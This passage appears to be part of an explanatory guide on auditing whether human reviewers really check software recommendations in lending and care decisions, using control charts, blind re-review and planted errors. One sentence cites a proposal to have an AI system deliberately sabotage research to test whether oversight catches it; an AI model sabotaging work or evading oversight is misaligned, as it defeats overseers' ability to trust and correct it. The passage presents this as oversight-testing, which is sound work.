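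How worrying that is depends on how often the software is wrong. If 2% of its recommendations were wrong, careful officers should have made about 60 corrections. Even officers who caught only one mistake in ten would have made about six, and the chance of their making none would be about one in 400. At that error rate, an override rate below 0.1% would mean that officers catch fewer than 5% of the errors.

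The lack of overrides could also mean that the model is very accurate. If it were wrong once in 10,000 cases, the officers would have seen only 0.3 mistakes on average, and zero overrides would be the most likely result. The log contains the software's recommendations but not the right answers, so testing this explanation requires someone to reread some of the files.

### A slow fall in referrals

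The referral rate needs different treatment because auditors look for changes in it over time. A control chart separates real changes from random variation by setting limits around a baseline rate, usually three standard deviations on either side:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a lender handles 20,000 applications a month and has an approved referral rate of 8%, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is about 0.19 percentage points. Limits three standard deviations either side of 8% are roughly 7.4% and 8.6%. If nothing has changed, the rate should fall outside them in only about three months in 1,000.

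Now suppose that the rate falls by a quarter of a point each month:

| Month | Referral rate | Fall from the approved 8% | Fall from the month before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7.50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7.25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the baseline fixed at 8%, the chart flags the fall in month three. But if an analyst resets the baseline each month to the previous month's rate and keeps the limits the same width, each fall of 0.25 points stays inside the limit of nearly 0.6 points. The chart would never flag this steady decline, even though referrals would reach zero after 32 months. In practice, random variation would set off an occasional alarm, but the lender might dismiss it because the next month would probably look normal.

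The baseline should therefore be the last approved rate, and it should change only when the people responsible for the review path approve a new one. This is the same precaution as comparing the log with the approved procedure rather than with recent practice.

A control chart can also give false alarms. If the lender starts advertising to wealthier customers, fewer applicants may score inside the referral band, which would lower the referral rate even though the review path works as before. The auditor can check this by running the old referral rules on the new applications. If the old rules would still have referred 8%, somebody changed the rules or the settings. If they would have referred 7.25%, the applicants or their scores changed.

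### Reading the files again without the recommendation

Blind re-review gives the auditor an independent estimate of how often the software was wrong, which the log doesn't contain. An experienced reviewer gets a random sample of past cases, with each file as it stood on the day of the decision. She decides each case without seeing the score, the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer, and the auditor compares her decisions with the software's recommendations.

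Suppose that officers reviewed 10,000 cases last year and overrode 24 recommendations, all of them correctly. A blind re-review of 500 cases finds that the software was wrong in 20, or 4%. The calculation then has three steps:

1. If 4% of all 10,000 recommendations were wrong, there were about 400 wrong ones.
2. A sample of 500 leaves some uncertainty. A 95% interval (by the Wilson method, which suits small percentages) runs from 2.6% to 6.1%, or roughly 260 to 610 wrong recommendations.
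3. The officers corrected 24 of them. Dividing 24 by 400 gives a catch rate of 6%, with a range from about 4% (24 ÷ 610) to 9% (24 ÷ 260).

Even at the top of that range, officers missed more than nine in ten mistakes. About 376 people probably got a wrong result that a reviewer had signed, and the sample would identify only about 19 of them.

The calculation uses all 24 overrides in the full log, rather than the number of mistakes officers corrected among the 20 in the sample. At a catch rate of 6%, the auditor would expect to find only about one corrected mistake in the sample, which is too few for a useful estimate. The auditor should also read all 24 override files, because an override that replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one doesn't count as a catch.

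The re-reviewer can make mistakes too. If she wrongly rejects 1% of correct recommendations, about five of the 20 apparent errors are her own. The estimate then falls from 400 wrong recommendations to about 300, and the catch rate rises to 8%. Having two people read each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces these mistakes. It also shows which cases are close enough for reasonable reviewers to disagree, and the auditor shouldn't count those as clear errors.

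At ten minutes a file, one blind reading of 500 files takes about 83 hours. Blind re-review works less well when mistakes are rare. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 500 will often contain no mistakes. The auditor could sample more cases from groups where she expects errors, such as scores near the cut-off, and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

An organisation can also have reviewers judge cases blind as part of their daily work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests making reviewers record an independent judgment before they see the recommendation, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. If a lender initially hid the recommendation on a random 5% of referrals, it could continuously estimate how often its officers and software disagree. If officers disagree with the software in 5% of these cases but in almost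 none of the others, then seeing the recommendation, or the effort of rejecting it, is probably changing their decisions.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal for AI developers to examine past defects and establish how far people or software had reviewed each one. A lender could do the same with every refusal it later reversed, checking whether an officer had opened the file and for how long. These cases aren't a random sample, so the lender can't use them to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes, but they may show why reviewers missed these ones.

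### Planted errors

An auditor can also test reviewers by giving them cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it.

The largest set of evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), who analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This matters because a test is useful only if it predicts performance on the job. Earlier evidence was weaker. One study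 they cite found a modest correlation between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

To test reviewers of loans or care requests, the auditor could copy old cases in which the organisation later admitted a mistake, change the names and other identifying details, and place the copies in the normal queue. If she plants 50 and the reviewers catch five, the catch rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. That interval is too wide to distinguish poor reviewers from very poor ones, but it rules out that they catch most of the planted mistakes. The result is also consistent with the 6% from the blind re-review.

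The result applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. An extra zero in the applicant's income is much easier to catch than a missing hospital letter. The auditor should choose errors that the software makes and that a careful person could find from the file. She should also avoid signs that a file is planted. In airport screening, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visual flaws in one in six planted images, though these had only a small effect on detection. A fictional borrower is a more obvious plant because he can't answer the phone, so the auditor must either have someone answer as the applicant or plant only errors that officers can find without a call.

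The queue should also contain planted cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for research on human oversight, says that effective oversight includes reducing the risks people introduce. For a lender, that means counting the correct recommendations that loan officers wrongly overturn as well as the mistakes they catch.

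Developers of advanced AI may soon run a similar test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes experiments in which an AI system is told to sabotage research, to see whether the developer's normal oversight catches it. Like a planted loan file, this tests how oversight works in practice.

### How many planted cases does it take to judge one person?

Fifty planted cases can show whether a team's review works, but not which members are good at it. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of individual scores, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects skill rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person.

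A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, estimates how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If 100 images give a reliability of *r* = 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. Airport screeners see enough bags to reach these numbers. A loan officer who reads 24 files a day, 2.9% of them planted, would need about 144 working days to see 100 planted files and more than two years to see 390. These numbers come from luggage screening and may not transfer exactly to loans, but they are a good reason for a lender to judge the team's review process rather than individual officers.

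It would also be unfair to blame individuals before checking their working conditions. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. If a lender penalised officers for their results when they had only six minutes per file, it would be punishing them for its own staffing decision.

### Protecting real applicants during a test

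When an airport screener spots a planted image and presses a button, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. The screener must then examine the bag again without the image, in case it holds a real threat, but the passenger barely notices.

A planted error in a real loan or care application could do more damage. If the auditor changed the electrician's recommendation to "decline" and the officer missed the change, the electrician could be wrongly refused. Fictional cases avoid this risk, so the auditor should use them wherever possible. If a test must use a real application, the software should hold the result, reveal the test as soon as the reviewer signs, and send the case to someone else for a fresh decision before the applicant hears anything. Tests on real applications should never include urgent cases, such as an older person waiting to leave hospital.

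The lender must also keep fictional cases out of its reports to credit bureaus and the data it uses to build its next scoring model. Reading 50 of these files at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours, so managers should add staff time or lower targets for the test period. Otherwise, real applicants will wait longer and get less of the reviewers' time.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, as the airport's screeners did, but not which cases are tests. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful. Planting errors also makes errors more common, and research on visual search has found that people detect common targets better than rare ones. Both effects would raise the measured catch rate above its normal level, so a low catch rate is stronger evidence than a high one. With 50 planted cases among 10,000, the change in frequency is small.

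### Why not require a minimum number of overrides?

Suppose a manager requires officers to override the software in 2% of 3,000 reviews, or 60 times, but the software made only six mistakes. Even officers who caught all six would have to change 54 correct decisions to meet the quota. Some applicants would get loans they can't repay and others would be wrongly refused, so the decisions would get worse even though the override rate looked healthy.

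A target for catching planted errors is harder for reviewers to meet without checking the files, as long as the organisation also counts false alarms. But staff may learn to recognise planted files, so the auditor has to keep replacing them. The airport in the study replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

Supervisors who want few overrides can keep that goal. Blind re-review and planted errors can show whether overrides are rare because the software is accurate or because officers have stopped reading.

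### When to require new approval or suspend the system

An audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that two AI companies that publish measures of automation and oversight have not set levels at which those measures would trigger limits. Lenders and public agencies can avoid this by agreeing on the levels before they have a reason to explain away a bad result.

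The findings below call for different responses. The thresholds are suggestions, and an organisation whose mistakes could cause serious injury should set stricter ones.

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The referral rate moves outside the limits around its approved baseline | Explain the change within a month, or seek new approval |
| The share of reviews below the minimum reading time doubles | New approval, with a staffing plan |
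| Someone wants to change the referral rules, the review screen, the timeout or reviewers' targets | New approval before the change takes effect |
| The catch rate may be below the agreed minimum, but the interval includes that minimum | Repeat the test with more cases |
| The whole interval for the catch rate lies below the agreed minimum | Suspend, and re-review past cases |
| Reviewers can't open files, or the system ignores their overrides | Suspend immediately |
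| The system closes referred cases without the human decision that the policy requires | Suspend immediately |

If the agreed minimum catch rate is 50%, reviewers who catch five of 50 planted errors clearly fail, because the confidence interval for their catch rate ends at 21%. If they catch 20 of 50, or 40%, the interval is 28% to 54%, so the auditor can't be sure whether they fail. If they catch 80 of 200, also 40%, they clearly fail because the interval narrows to 33% to 47%.

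Suspension should stop only some decisions. A lender whose officers no longer catch wrong refusals can keep approving applicants above its referral band, but it should hold refusals inside the band until someone has really read them. The main danger in the SBA's batches was wrong approvals, so holding back payments on flagged applications would have made sense. A care agency may need to provide temporary help while people wait.

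The organisation also has to deal with past decisions. In the blind re-review example, it owes a new decision to the 19 or so people it has identified, and it should look for the other 350 or more. It could start with refusals that an officer signed without opening the file, and with cases that resemble the mistakes in the sample. If it can't re-read every file, it can write to the people concerned and offer a new review, though many will not reply.

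The policy's owner, such as a bank's credit committee, should look at the catch rate, the reading times and every change since the last approval together before approving the policy again. It can then pay for more reviewers, openly narrow the referral band, or end human review if the law allows it. If it ends human review, it should remove the review step from the written policy and tell applicants that software now makes the decision.
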